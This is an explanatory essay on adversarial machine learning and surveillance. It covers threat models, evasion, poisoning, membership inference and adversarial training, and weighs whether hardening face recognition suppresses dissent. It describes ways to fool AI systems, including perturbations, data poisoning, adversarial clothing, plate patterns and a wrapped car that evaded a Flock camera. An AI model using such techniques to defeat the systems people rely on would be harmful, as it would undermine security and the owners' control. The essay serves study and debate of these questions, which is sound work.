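# Whose evasion should an AI system resist? Robustness, surveillance and dissent

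## What is an adversary to an AI system?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people deliberately make AI systems fail and how engineers prevent it. Engineers aim for robustness, which is how well a system keeps giving the output its owner wants when someone tries to make it fail. Early work dealt with spam filters, and in 2004 researchers showed that a sender could alter a message to get it through. By 2013 two groups had found an effective way to alter pictures so that neural networks mislabel them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks, recounts this history. Researchers in the field call the spammer an adversary, along with anyone else whom a system's designers expect to try to make it fail. They use the word without judging whether that person is in the wrong.

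*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) points out that a facial recognition system cannot tell whether a masked person is a protester or a bank robber. In 2019 the Metropolitan Police filmed passers-by in Romford, London, from a parked van, using software that compares live faces with photos on a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. In The Independent's *Police stop people for covering their faces from facial recognition camera*, Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, said that one man saw the warning placards, pulled the top of his jumper over the lower half of his face and walked past with his head down. She said that officers stopped him, asked for identification and fined him £90 after he swore at them. The police said that he had been acting suspiciously and had made threats. The same deployment led officers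 to arrest a 15-year-old boy on suspicion of robbery, though they released him without further action. If the boy had pulled up his jumper too, the software would have received an image with half a face missing from both of them.

Officers at Romford inferred a motive from the jumper, but people interpret such behaviour differently. Fussey and Murray (2019) watched six of the ten trials. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* observes that in research ethics a person who avoids the cameras is exercising a right not to take part, while in policing the same behaviour may be treated as suspicious. The force has since used the cameras at a protest for the first time, Aaj TV's *Police expand live facial recognition use across London streets* reports, and it plans to install fixed ones across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to Local Government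 Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras*.

Any such system involves three parties. The developer builds it. The deployer runs it, as the police did in Romford. The subject is the person it watches, sorts or judges, often without that person's agreement. In Romford, this meant everyone who walked past the van. Here, "owner" means whichever of the developer and the deployer decides what the system should output. The owner and the subject may want the same thing, as when a self-driving car detects a pedestrian, and robustness then serves them both.

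Designers write a threat model to state whom they expect a system to resist, and what that adversary wants, knows and can do. Vassilev and colleagues give the usual categories. An adversary may want to stop the system from working, make it give wrong answers or extract private information from it. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows the whole system, to "black-box", where the attacker knows little or nothing of its workings. Capabilities include controlling the training data, controlling what the finished system receives, and being able to send it queries. The man in the jumper fits this scheme. He wanted a wrong answer (or none), knew nothing about the software and controlled only his own appearance. Vassilev and colleagues call what he did an integrity violation, which forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives", meaning the objectives its owner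 intended.

Deployers have a threat model even if they never write one down. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), a study of ways to stop outsiders from training copies of a model on its outputs, argues that whoever installs such a defence adopts a threat model, knowingly or not. Vishwanath and Omkar (2018), in *A Supervised Learning Methodology for Real-Time Disguised Face Recognition in the Wild*, imply one with a single noun when they explain the need for their method by situations in which "intruders have their faces masked". The method locates 20 points on a face and compares the distances and angles between them, and none of this depends on whether the wearer is an intruder.

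### Four kinds of attack

Evasion means altering the input to a working AI system so that the system misses or misreads it. In *Hacking AI*, Lohn (2020) used a photograph of a university hall that an image classifier had labelled a castle with 85.8% confidence. After Lohn made changes too slight for most people to notice, the classifier labelled the picture a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. Such a change, chosen to make a model err, is called a perturbation. Evasion outside the laboratory tends to be cruder. US state agencies used face checks from the company ID.me to verify people claiming unemployment benefit. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool these checks, some with masks and some with videos of other people. Vassilev and colleagues give the motive as fraud. Albert and colleagues describe how photographers could use evasion to protect people at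 a protest, by altering pictures before posting them so that face recognition software does not pick out anyone in the crowd.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters the data on which a model will train so that the trained model behaves differently. Gmail's spam filter learned continuously from incoming mail, and around 2016 spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain it to let later malicious messages through. An artist may do something similar to protect her work, by altering the pictures she posts so that a model trained on copies of them learns her style incorrectly.

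Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, without altering anything. Training reduces a model's error on the examples it uses, so the error is often lower on those examples than on new ones. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker submits a record, measures the model's error and infers that the record was in the training data if the error falls below a threshold. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. But a person who suspects that a face recognition company used her photograph could run the same test, and Albert and colleagues suggest that the result might help her decide whether she can bring a court case. The evidence would be statistical, since any threshold produces some false positives and false negatives.

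Model inversion works backwards from a model to private features of the data behind it. According to Vassilev and colleagues it recovers a typical member of a class and cannot directly recover an actual training record. In a face recogniser, though, each class may be one person, and a typical member of that class is a likeness of that person, which a stalker could want. The protective example in Albert and colleagues concerns credit. When a lender's model is closed to inspection, an attack that draws out its workings may be one of the few ways to learn whether race or sex affects its decisions. (Strictly, an attack that retrieves the model itself is what Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction, a near relation.)

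Some researchers want to build the protective versions deliberately. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018) calls for defences that let affected people counter a system from outside by changing its inputs rather than its code. *POTs* (2018), short for "protective optimization technologies", lists candidates, including perturbations that stop an automatic copyright detector from taking down a clip that is legal as fair use. To the detector's owner, these perturbations are an evasion attack like any other. Albert and colleagues conclude that defences against such attacks can also shut out dissent and research.

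### Where the owner's choices enter the training

The standard recipe for a robust model fits on one line:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For a camera, the input *x* is the list of brightness values that make up one image, and *y* is the output that the owner has declared correct for that image. The small delta, δ, is a change to the image, so *x* + δ is the altered image. The capital delta, Δ, is the set of all changes that the designers have decided to defend against. The model is *f*, and θ (theta) stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *L* is the loss, a score that rises as the model's output gets further from *y*. The "max" is the attack, which picks the change from Δ that gives the highest loss on this image. 𝔼 averages that loss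 over *D*, the mix of images and correct outputs that the owner expects in use. The "min" is the search for parameters that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective this role in deep learning and showed how to pursue it. For each training image, their program starts from a random permitted change, takes small steps in whichever direction raises the loss, and moves the change back into Δ whenever a step takes it outside. Then it adjusts θ so that the model does better on the altered image, and repeats. In their experiments, Δ allowed every pixel to shift by up to a small fixed amount. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best model for handwritten digits stayed above 89% accuracy, and their model for small colour photographs reached 46%.

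The method is attractive because no permitted attack works if the loss is low for every change in Δ. This holds regardless of who makes the change. Mądry and colleagues say that the designer must first specify which attacks to resist. The designer also chooses the loss and the data, and supplies the "correct" answer for each image. The line above includes the subject's interest only if someone puts it there.

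### A camera that must see past scarves

Suppose a police force wants a camera that still recognises faces in winter. Let *x* be a bare-faced photograph of one woman and *y* her identity, and let Δ consist of no change, a cap, sunglasses and a scarf. Each δ in Δ is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered photograph and *x*. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If that probability is 0.95 when her face is bare, 0.80 with the cap, 0.60 with the sunglasses and 0.20 with the scarf, the losses are 0.05, 0.22, 0.51 and 1.61. The "max" selects the scarf, and training changes the parameters to reduce its loss. Once that loss drops below 0.51, the sunglasses become the worst case, and training reduces their loss instead.

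A woman may wear a scarf against the cold, for her religion, to attend a demonstration or to rob a shop. The pixels and the loss are the same in each case. The formula doesn't include her motive, so the scarf belongs to Δ, the set of allowed perturbations, in all four.

Research on disguised faces shows these choices in practice. For *Disguised Face Identification (DFI) with Facial KeyPoints using Spatial Fusion Convolutional Network*, Singh, Reddy and colleagues (2017) photographed 25 people aged 18 to 30 in ten disguises, four of which included a scarf. Their network learned to place 14 points on each face, three of them on the lips, and a second step identified the person from the angles between the points. The correct answer was a marked position for every point, and the loss was the squared distance between the network's output and a map of that position. They trained on a sample of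 disguises and did not search for the worst one, so their method has no "max", but the list of ten disguises serves as Δ. *Recognizing Disguised Faces in the Wild* (2018) offers a test set of 11,157 images of 1,000 people, including "impersonators", a label it uses for people who resemble someone else "intentionally or unintentionally".

A different owner could run the same mathematics to the opposite effect. If the correct answer for a covered face were "no identification", a model that named the woman behind the scarf would incur the loss, and training would produce a camera that no trick could induce to identify her. An owner could also leave scarves out of Δ, or make the loss heavier for naming the wrong person than for missing the right one. This last choice is a practical one. In the six London trials that Fussey and Murray observed, officers who stopped 22 people on the strength of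 a match found that 14 of them were not the person on the list. It is even possible to give the subject a term of her own:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big] + \lambda H(\theta)$$

where *H* measures some harm to subjects, such as how often the model names people who are on no list, and λ (lambda) is the weight which that harm receives. The standard objective is the case in which λ is zero. Somebody would still have to choose *H* and λ, and that somebody is normally the owner.

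### Rain, blur and people

Systems also fail when nobody is attacking them. Singh and colleagues' network put its points within five pixels of the right place 85% of the time against plain backgrounds and 56% of the time against cluttered ones, and clutter has no intentions. Vassilev and colleagues leave such failures out of their catalogue because no adversary causes them. The distinction has a mathematical side. Rain falls on a lens at random, so the relevant quantity is the average loss over the weather, whereas an attacker looks for the single worst change. An average can never exceed a maximum:

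$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim W}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

Here *W* is the range of changes that weather produces, and the inequality holds as long as all of them lie inside Δ. A camera hardened against people who smear or blur its view is therefore also hardened against rain that does the same. However, training against worst cases usually sacrifices some accuracy on clean images.

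Robustness to accidents does not guarantee robustness to attackers, since a model that copes with rain on average may still fail on the one pattern that an attacker would look for. In practice it often helps against them, partly because attackers use distortions that also occur by accident. Researchers who examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain found 100 deliberate evasions, which used cropping, masking and blurring rather than calculated perturbations. A detector that coped better with poor images would have caught more of them.

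Random noise can even yield a guarantee against deliberate attack. The technique, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of an image, adds different noise to each and takes the model's most frequent answer. A small change to the original barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the size of change that the vote is sure to survive:

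$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

Here σ (sigma) is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winning answer's share of the vote, *p*₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5 and the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the limit *r* is about 0.64. An attacker could shift 100 pixels by 0.06 each, a change of size 0.6, and stay within that limit. A scarf that alters 5,000 pixels by 0.3 each makes a change of size 21 or so, far outside it. Cullen and colleagues add that the guarantee does not show that the answer was right, or that nobody had tampered with the image before the system received it.

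That guarantee doesn't cover scarves, so developers add pictures of people wearing them to the training data. Even if a developer does this only because winter clothing spoils the results, and its threat model lists only bad weather, the camera will then also recognise the man in the jumper.

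## Is it always good to make an AI system harder to fool?

There is good reason to harden AI systems by default, because a system that is easy to fool can harm people who never tried to fool it. If a face check accepts a mask, a thief can claim benefits in someone else's name. If a medical model reveals whose records it was trained on, patients lose their privacy. An unreliable face recogniser can lead police to the wrong person, and a shopkeeper who has been robbed wants it to identify the robber even if he wore a scarf.

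*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) argues for robustness on security grounds, since neural networks that detect intruders or malicious software will fail if adversaries can change their behaviour to evade them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds two reasons that don't involve criminals. Attacking a model reveals its worst-case performance, which its average accuracy hides. It also shows how differently people and machines see, because a perturbation can reduce a model that beats humans at a task to random guessing.

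Leaving a system easy to fool is also a poor way to protect people. A weakness in a camera that identifies people helps only those who know about it, and a professional thief has more time to learn it than a student going to her first demonstration. The camera still identifies everyone else. Someone who thinks the police should not scan crowds could campaign for a ban, which would protect the whole crowd.

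Researchers also cannot confine a technique for improving robustness to positive applications, however they define "positive", as *DVERGE* (2020) concludes. The paper presents a way to train several image classifiers together so that each has different weak spots. Under earlier methods of this kind, more than 60% of the attacks that fooled one classifier could also fool another in the group, and DVERGE cut that to under 6%. The method does not depend on what the pictures show, so it could harden a tumour detector or a camera pointed at a picket line. The case for hardening by default therefore depends on the good uses outweighing the bad ones, and the paper calls the overall effect "not clear-cut".

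Making an AI system harder to fool also has drawbacks. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020), which shows how to turn standard learning methods into robust ones, concedes that robustness may not be worth the lost accuracy in some applications. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) weighs the cost of robustness against the likelihood of each kind of attack and concludes that most companies would do better not to start with robustness. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), a work of philosophy, argues that a model needs to resist only the attacks that are likely where people use it, and that keeping adversaries away from the model may work just as well. These exceptions do little for protesters, though, because police cameras stand in public streets, where people are quite likely to cover their faces and the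 police cannot keep them away from the cameras.

### Safe from whom?

In 2019, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced a challenge to build defences for machine learning (ML), stating, "We must ensure ML is safe and incapable of being deceived". Albert and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that DARPA had not specified whom ML should be safe from or who might be deceiving it. The person interfering with a system might be a thief, but could also be a pro-democracy protester or an academic checking who is included in the training data. They therefore argue that hardening a system is a political decision, and they draw on two older ideas to explain how.

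One comes from Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that the design of a thing can determine who gets to do what. Winner's best-known example is the low bridges over the parkways between New York City and Long Island. According to Winner, there was evidence that the builders kept them low to keep buses off the roads, which shut out people who relied on public transport, mostly poorer New Yorkers of colour. Scholars dispute the history, and Albert and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper whose title counts the bridges among "Urban Legends". The argument about AI does not depend on the builders' motive. A bridge too low for a bus stops the bus whatever the architect intended, and a hardened camera likewise recognises the protester even if its developer only meant it to work in winter conditions.

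The other idea is James C. Scott's concept of legibility. Scott described how states replaced complicated local customs of landholding and naming with standard records that central officials could read. Face recognition makes a crowd legible in a similar way, by letting officials list the names of the people in it. People who cover their faces make the crowd a little less legible, and making the software harder to fool reverses that.

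Albert and colleagues argue that voting against such systems is often not a workable alternative to fooling them, because they are deployed so quickly and widely that their subjects can neither opt out nor use democratic processes to control the deployment. Clearview AI, which built a face search tool from pictures it had scraped from the web, required anyone who wanted to opt out to send it an image of their government identification.

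Hardening can also block the protective attacks that Albert and colleagues want to preserve: testing whether a company trained its face recogniser on someone's photograph, altering protest pictures with tools such as EqualAIs so that software is less likely to detect the faces, and probing a lender's model for bias. This can happen even if nobody intends to suppress dissent or research. Albert and colleagues mainly propose a set of human rights commitments for vendors, and do not ask developers to leave every system vulnerable to attack.

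Some of these examples are stronger than others. A court could order a company to open its training data or lending model to an inspector, who would then not need to attack the system, and defences against membership inference could keep protecting patients. A protester facing a police camera has no such alternative. However, the 2020 paper only describes a scenario in which protesters and a state keep outdoing each other, and documents no case in which hardening a system led to an arrest. Hardening could plausibly harm people this way, but how often it has done so is unknown.

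### Attacks as neutral tools

*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) holds that an attack is morally neutral in itself and that its effect depends on the context and the user's intent. One person may use a perturbation to get past a spam filter and another to keep her holiday photos out of a face search engine. The paper calls for a branch of the field that treats the adversary as an ally. This branch would use the lessons of robustness research to reduce problems in people's lives, or to make beneficial applications possible, without introducing new kinds of harm to society.

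Their survey shows how varied such uses are. Someone can alter a photograph before posting it so that an image generator produces unrealistic results from it. A developer can plant a hidden trigger in its own model, as a saboteur might, and later use it to prove that a copy of the model is its own. Researchers have made an English-language model fill gaps in protein sequences, using a technique first developed to hijack other people's models.

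This view works well for cases in which the weaker party runs the model. Some ad blockers use image recognition to find adverts on a web page, and Al-Maliki and colleagues cite research in which imperceptible changes to the page got adverts past them. Here the reader runs the model and the advertiser attacks it. Hardening the ad blocker gives the reader more control, so opposing all hardening would mean siding with the advertiser in this case.

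But the word "neutral" obscures a difference in what people can do. Only someone who controls a model can harden it, while a person walking past a police camera can only try to fool it. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good*, object that any technology can favour some people at the expense of others, as when faster processing of large datasets mainly helps whoever has the most data. A developer also can't wait to judge by use, because they have to decide whether to train on scarves before anyone has worn one in front of the camera. Outside security applications, Al-Maliki and colleagues do not assume that anyone will defend the system under attack, but police forces and large platforms do defend theirs.

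They make a stronger case when they doubt that academic attacks matter much in practice. They cite an estimate that about 60 of 6,000 papers on the subject used realistic settings, and evidence that real attackers prefer simpler tricks. If so, a defence against calculated perturbations will stop few criminals and few protesters. But wearing a scarf is one of those simpler tricks, and developers can train a camera system to recognise people who wear one.

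### What researchers assume

Albert, Delano and two colleagues studied what robustness researchers themselves believe, using statements those researchers had written about their own work. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring authors to state the broader impact of their work, good and bad. The team searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for strings such as "adversar", "robust" and "poison", and found 154 papers. They read these and kept the 91 about attacks on models or defences against them, leaving out attacks on the privacy of training data, such as membership inference.

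The four researchers began with the 16 papers the conference had selected as "spotlights". They read most of them and noted recurring assumptions, two of which became labels. All four then labelled the spotlight papers, and two coders drawn at random labelled each of the other 75. When coders disagreed, they discussed the paper until they agreed. Of the 91 papers, 88 had an impact statement.

| Assumption in the statement | Present | Absent | Could not tell |
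|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness is good in itself | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Attackers are bad and defenders are good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

70% of the statements treated robustness as a final value, meaning something good whatever the system is for. The abstract also attributes the other assumption, that attackers are villains, to "most" researchers, but only 38 of the 88 statements (43%) made it. Those 38 are 83% of the 46 statements that the coders could classify, but this supports a weaker claim, since authors who mention attackers' morals at all may be the ones who think of them as villains. The coders quote the passage from *DVERGE* about positive applications as one of the exceptions, though they complain that it still treats technology as neutral.

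Other counts suggest that few authors had thought about the question for long. In 58 statements they mainly restated their conclusions or their plans for future work, and in 43 they mentioned no negative impact. The most common worry, in 23 statements, was security, usually the risk that adversaries might use a published attack. Only 13 statements mentioned other harms to society. Military bodies helped fund 32 of the 91 papers, although the study cannot show whether this influenced what anyone wrote.

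These findings come from one conference in one year. The statements were compulsory and mostly brief, so some authors may have written only what was conventional, and those who didn't mention protesters may still think they matter. The sample also includes a few papers like *Adversarial Blocking Bandits*, which concerns a mathematical model of repeated choices where "adversarial" just means that the pay-offs may change in the worst possible way.

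The coders also had a stake in the result. Albert and Kumar co-wrote the 2020 paper on the politics of the field, and Kulynych co-wrote *POTs*, the proposal for protective perturbations. They settled disagreements among themselves and published no figure for how often they disagreed. Coders without that history might well have moved some statements into the last column. They would have had to move 51 of the 62 to make the two sides equal on robustness, so the main finding probably holds, but the finding about good and bad people is much less certain.

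### "Attack", "malicious", "object"

Browne, Swift and Nurmikko-Fuller (2020) argue in *Camera Adversaria* that the language used in research on fooling AI systems presumes the system is good and discourages people from resisting it. They built a phone camera app that adds a faint pattern to photographs so that image classifiers misread them. In their demonstration, a classifier correctly labels a picture of a screwdriver, then labels it a quill when the filter is on. In the research behind such methods, they repeatedly found references to "attacks" and "maliciously constructed" inputs, and one survey quoted Sun Tzu on knowing the enemy. A warning about "malicious adversaries" appears even in the paper their filter is based on. They found no one in the field who had tried to give these methods to people under surveillance, not even a team that had built a mobile app just to demonstrate its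 own method.

Browne and colleagues selected their quotations, so the 2021 count is better evidence of how common the attitude was. Their own wording is open to a similar complaint. They call the perturbation "entirely defensive" because it destroys nothing and confuses the software only about a single image. That is true of a holiday photograph, but also of the videos that fraudsters showed to ID.me's face checks, where confusing the software about a single face could release a payment. Calling it "defence" assumes an answer to the moral question, just as calling it an "attack" does. They concede that the app is a stopgap, which better classifiers may overcome, and that it cannot replace social change.

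Computer vision papers often refer to human beings as "objects", another habit of speech that makes the people in front of the camera hard to notice. Myra Cheng, one of the researchers behind *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), says in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that the word makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* analysed more than 40,000 papers and the patents that drew on them, and found that the amount of computer vision used in surveillance patents grew more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about human beings, according to a Nature Asia press release (2025) about the version in the journal *Nature*. These figures cover computer vision as a whole, and plenty of harmless software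 also extracts data about people. Still, they make it hard to regard surveillance as a rare misuse of image recognition, and to that extent they weaken the case for hardening by default.

### Should researchers build tools for resistance?

*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025), by Barez, Friend and colleagues based mainly at Oxford, argues that AI researchers should work on stronger privacy protection, explanations of models that courts could rely on, and "adversarial user tooling". Such tools include a phone that scrambles faces as it films, a program that disguises the pattern of someone's internet traffic, and clothing that confuses a camera. Authoritarian governments already have more data and resources than the people they watch, so even a tool that helps only a little may change the outcome for an individual activist.

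Barez and colleagues acknowledge that cloaking makes individuals responsible for a problem that institutions ought to solve, and that disadvantaged people may find the tools hardest to use. They add that platforms might ban the tools as malware, and that an arms race could make heavier surveillance seem normal.

They also answer five objections. One is that policy is the real bottleneck. They reply that many jurisdictions cannot check whether an opaque system obeys the law, and that technical safeguards would let regulators and courts do so. Another is that safeguards lend legitimacy to systems that governments should ban. They agree that some systems may deserve a ban, but reply that people need protection before it arrives, and afterwards too if nobody enforces it. A third is that "the corporate state will always win" an arms race. They reply that even a partial loss of accuracy can make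 repression more expensive or create doubt about evidence in court. They cite PGP, which encrypts email, and Tor, which conceals who is visiting a website, as precedents.

The remaining objections have less to do with evasion. One is that explanations of a model can leak sensitive data or invite manipulation, and Barez and colleagues respond by calling for formal methods with statistical guarantees. Others suggest that people could run models on their own devices to escape central control. Barez and colleagues welcome this, but note that companies and governments still run most systems centrally.

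The five objections don't include the one a police officer would raise first, that a tool which hides an activist also hides a burglar. This omission is surprising because it is the best argument for robustness as a default. The comparison with PGP and Tor is also less close than it seems. Both protect their users by being hard to break, so they are robust systems used by people whom a state might watch. A face scrambler depends on a weakness in someone else's model, which the model's owner can fix.

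The privacy part of the programme conflicts with membership inference, one of the attacks that Albert and colleagues wanted to preserve. Barez and colleagues favour differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can affect a trained model. It would protect a patient from membership inference, but it would also stop a researcher from using the same attack to find out whose photographs a company had taken.

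### Have attitudes changed since 2021?

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 count, which drew on the separate impact statements in NeurIPS papers. NeurIPS replaced those statements with a checklist for its 2021 conference, as *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explains. Authors can now discuss harms anywhere in the paper, or mark the question as not applicable.

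Two recent papers show how little some authors write about the impact of their work. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) answers "not applicable" and adds that the work had no direct impacts. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) argues that because it identifies new factors behind adversarial attacks, it "should rather have a positive impact on the society". Two papers cannot represent a field, but either answer would have fitted easily into the 2020 sample.

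Official guidance can be read as both discouraging and encouraging work that makes AI systems harder to fool. In its current code of ethics, NeurIPS (2026) strongly discourages work that others could use to deny people rights such as privacy and free speech. Taken literally, that covers almost any method for making face recognition harder to fool. But the NeurIPS checklist, which *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reproduces, suggests "providing defenses in addition to attacks" as a way to mitigate harm. A researcher who published a way to hide from cameras could follow this advice by also publishing a way to defeat that method. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for language research, makes the same suggestion but also asks authors whether their work might benefit some people while harming others.

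Newer research on how the subjects of a system can act together offers clearer signs of change. *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises theory and experiments in which even a small group of a platform's users could steer what its model learned by coordinating changes to their own data. In December 2025 the Algorithmic Collective Action workshop brought this work to NeurIPS to discuss how participants can steer AI systems "toward a common good". Its organisers cite DoorDash couriers who jointly turned down work to raise their pay. The workshop shows that the topic has become respectable at the conference, but it reveals little about what the majority think, because a workshop attracts people who already care about its subject.

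One of its invited speakers, Tramèr (2025), whose earlier research had exposed the weakness of ad blockers, was sceptical of the tools. Part of the talk, "When everyone attacks", dealt with why popular collective defences against AI do not work as promised. Tramèr proposed instead an AI system that represents its user's interests and stands between the user and digital content. Advertisers and propagandists would have good reason to try to fool such a system, and its user would want it to be as robust as possible.

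## Can people hide from AI cameras?

People have fooled some AI cameras, mostly in small tests and against software that the testers chose. Nobody seems to have shown that a garment on sale reliably defeats the cameras that police forces use. Evasion tools also differ in what they hide. For example, a patterned shirt may stop software from detecting a person while the camera still records her face.

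### How a printed pattern works

A detector is a program that locates people, faces or vehicles in an image. It gives each candidate region a confidence score and reports an object only if the score reaches a threshold:

$$s(x+\delta)\ge\tau$$

As in the training formula, *x* is the image and δ is a change to it, here caused by the pattern on someone's clothes or car. The score for "person" or "car" is *s*, and τ (tau) is the threshold for detection. If τ is 0.75, a pattern that lowers a woman's score from 0.90 to 0.74 hides her from the software, but one that lowers it only to 0.76 does not. A guard watching the screen would see her either way.

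Patterns can lower the score because a detector learns from examples. Simon Weckert, a Berlin artist who designed such a shirt, explains in Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* that AI systems never learned what a human is, only "what humans statistically look like in millions of training images". A neural network's early layers respond to edges, contrasts and textures, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. A pattern full of misleading edges can outweigh the evidence from the wearer's head and limbs. But designers tune such patterns to particular models, and a model trained on other images may give those edges less weight.

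Video makes the task harder, because the pattern has to work in frame after frame. Rachele Didero, who founded the Italian knitwear company Cap_able, puts her clothes' success rate at around 60% against YOLO, a popular family of open-source detectors, according to The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe*. If that figure applied to each frame separately, the chance that YOLO would detect the wearer at least once in ten frames would be

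$$1-0.6^{10}\approx 0.994$$

Successive frames look alike, so a garment that works in one will often work in the next, and the true chance of being detected would lie between 40% and 99.4%. Even 40% is a high risk for someone who could be imprisoned after a single detection.

### Unnoticed, unnamed or unfilmed

| Aim | What happens if it works | What the operator still has |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat detection | The software registers no person, face or vehicle, so it raises no alert | Video in which a human can see everything |
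| Defeat identification | The software finds a face or car but gives no name, or the wrong one | Video, and a record that somebody was there |
| Block the recording | The camera captures no usable image of the face or plate | Whatever else is in the picture, such as clothes and companions |

Sellers and headlines often confuse detecting a person with recognising a face. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that NtechLab, a company that sells face recognition, said in 2023 that its software had found every face in a video from Cap_able. NtechLab had a commercial interest in saying so, but its statement doesn't contradict Didero's, because a jumper that keeps YOLO from recognising a body as a person still leaves the face uncovered.

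*Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between detecting a face and identifying it, using patterned snoods, loops of fabric that can be pulled up over the face. In videos of 22 white participants without disguises, the most accurate combination of programs found 391 faces. When the participants wore a snood printed with blobs, the combination that performed best against it found six, so detection mostly failed. With a snood printed with crosses, another combination found 378 faces but only 48% of the names it gave were right, so this snood impaired identification while barely affecting detection.

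Blocking the recording means interfering with the light that reaches the camera. For instance, some glasses reflect the infrared light that certain cameras use to map a face. An ordinary mask also works partly this way, since the camera records no image of the covered skin that someone could analyse later.

### Make-up, glasses and masks

In 2010, the artist Adam Harvey began designing CV Dazzle, a series of make-up and hair styles meant to hide faces from Viola-Jones, then a standard face detector. Viola-Jones detected faces by their typical arrangement of light and dark areas, which bold make-up broke up. The neural networks that later replaced it depend much less on any one arrangement, because they are trained on many faces in different light, at odd angles and partly covered.

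In a later essay for the journal *Umbau*, Harvey concluded that the old attacks "are no longer relevant" and that resistance to face recognition can only be collective. Harvey also wrote that attacking neural networks "makes them stronger," which is overstated, because a network that misses a face improves only if somebody collects the picture and trains the network on it. But companies that sell surveillance software have good reason to do this, and artists who exhibit their designs supply the pictures.

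In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues used glasses with brightly patterned frames to make face-recognition neural networks mistake the wearer for somebody else. Protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 relied on plain masks, which require no knowledge of the software. Albert and colleagues cite a Bloomberg article from that year, "Hong Kong Police Already Have AI Tech That Can Recognize Faces", though having the technology doesn't mean the police used it on crowds. The government's clearest response to the masks was to ban wearing them at public gatherings.

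### A plate, a car and a shirt

Flock Safety leases cameras to US police departments, shops and homeowners' associations. The cameras read number plates and log where and when each car passed. The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* describes how Benn Jordan, a YouTuber, responded with a pattern for the plate. People can still read the plate, but software misreads it or fails to find it. Jordan aimed the pattern at two widely available programs, YOLOv8 and OpenALPR. The article gives no success rate. Obscuring a plate is illegal in many places.

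Bill Swearingen, a security specialist in Kansas City, wants to hide whole vehicles and people. TechSpot reports that he told TechCrunch he had felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might track him. His project, noRecognition, uses a model that generates patterns, tests them on detection software and adjusts them when they fail. By his count, it has run about 31 million tests and beaten all 11 open-source detectors he tried. Some of these detectors also appear in systems associated with Flock, Clearview AI and Axon, which makes police body cameras. However, a detector is only one component of such a system.

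Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) adds that the tests were digital and that a pattern that beats one model often fails against others. Swearingen calls beating a single model "a solved problem for me" and says he is now looking for one pattern that works on many models. A person in the street needs such a pattern because she can't tell which model a camera uses.

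On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen and the video channel Donut Media wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he said afterwards. Cluley reported in *An "invisible" car?* (2026) that the camera filmed the car but its software logged nothing, that the wheels had been a problem, and that the wrap left the number plate uncovered. Carscoops cautioned in *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) that this was a single test.

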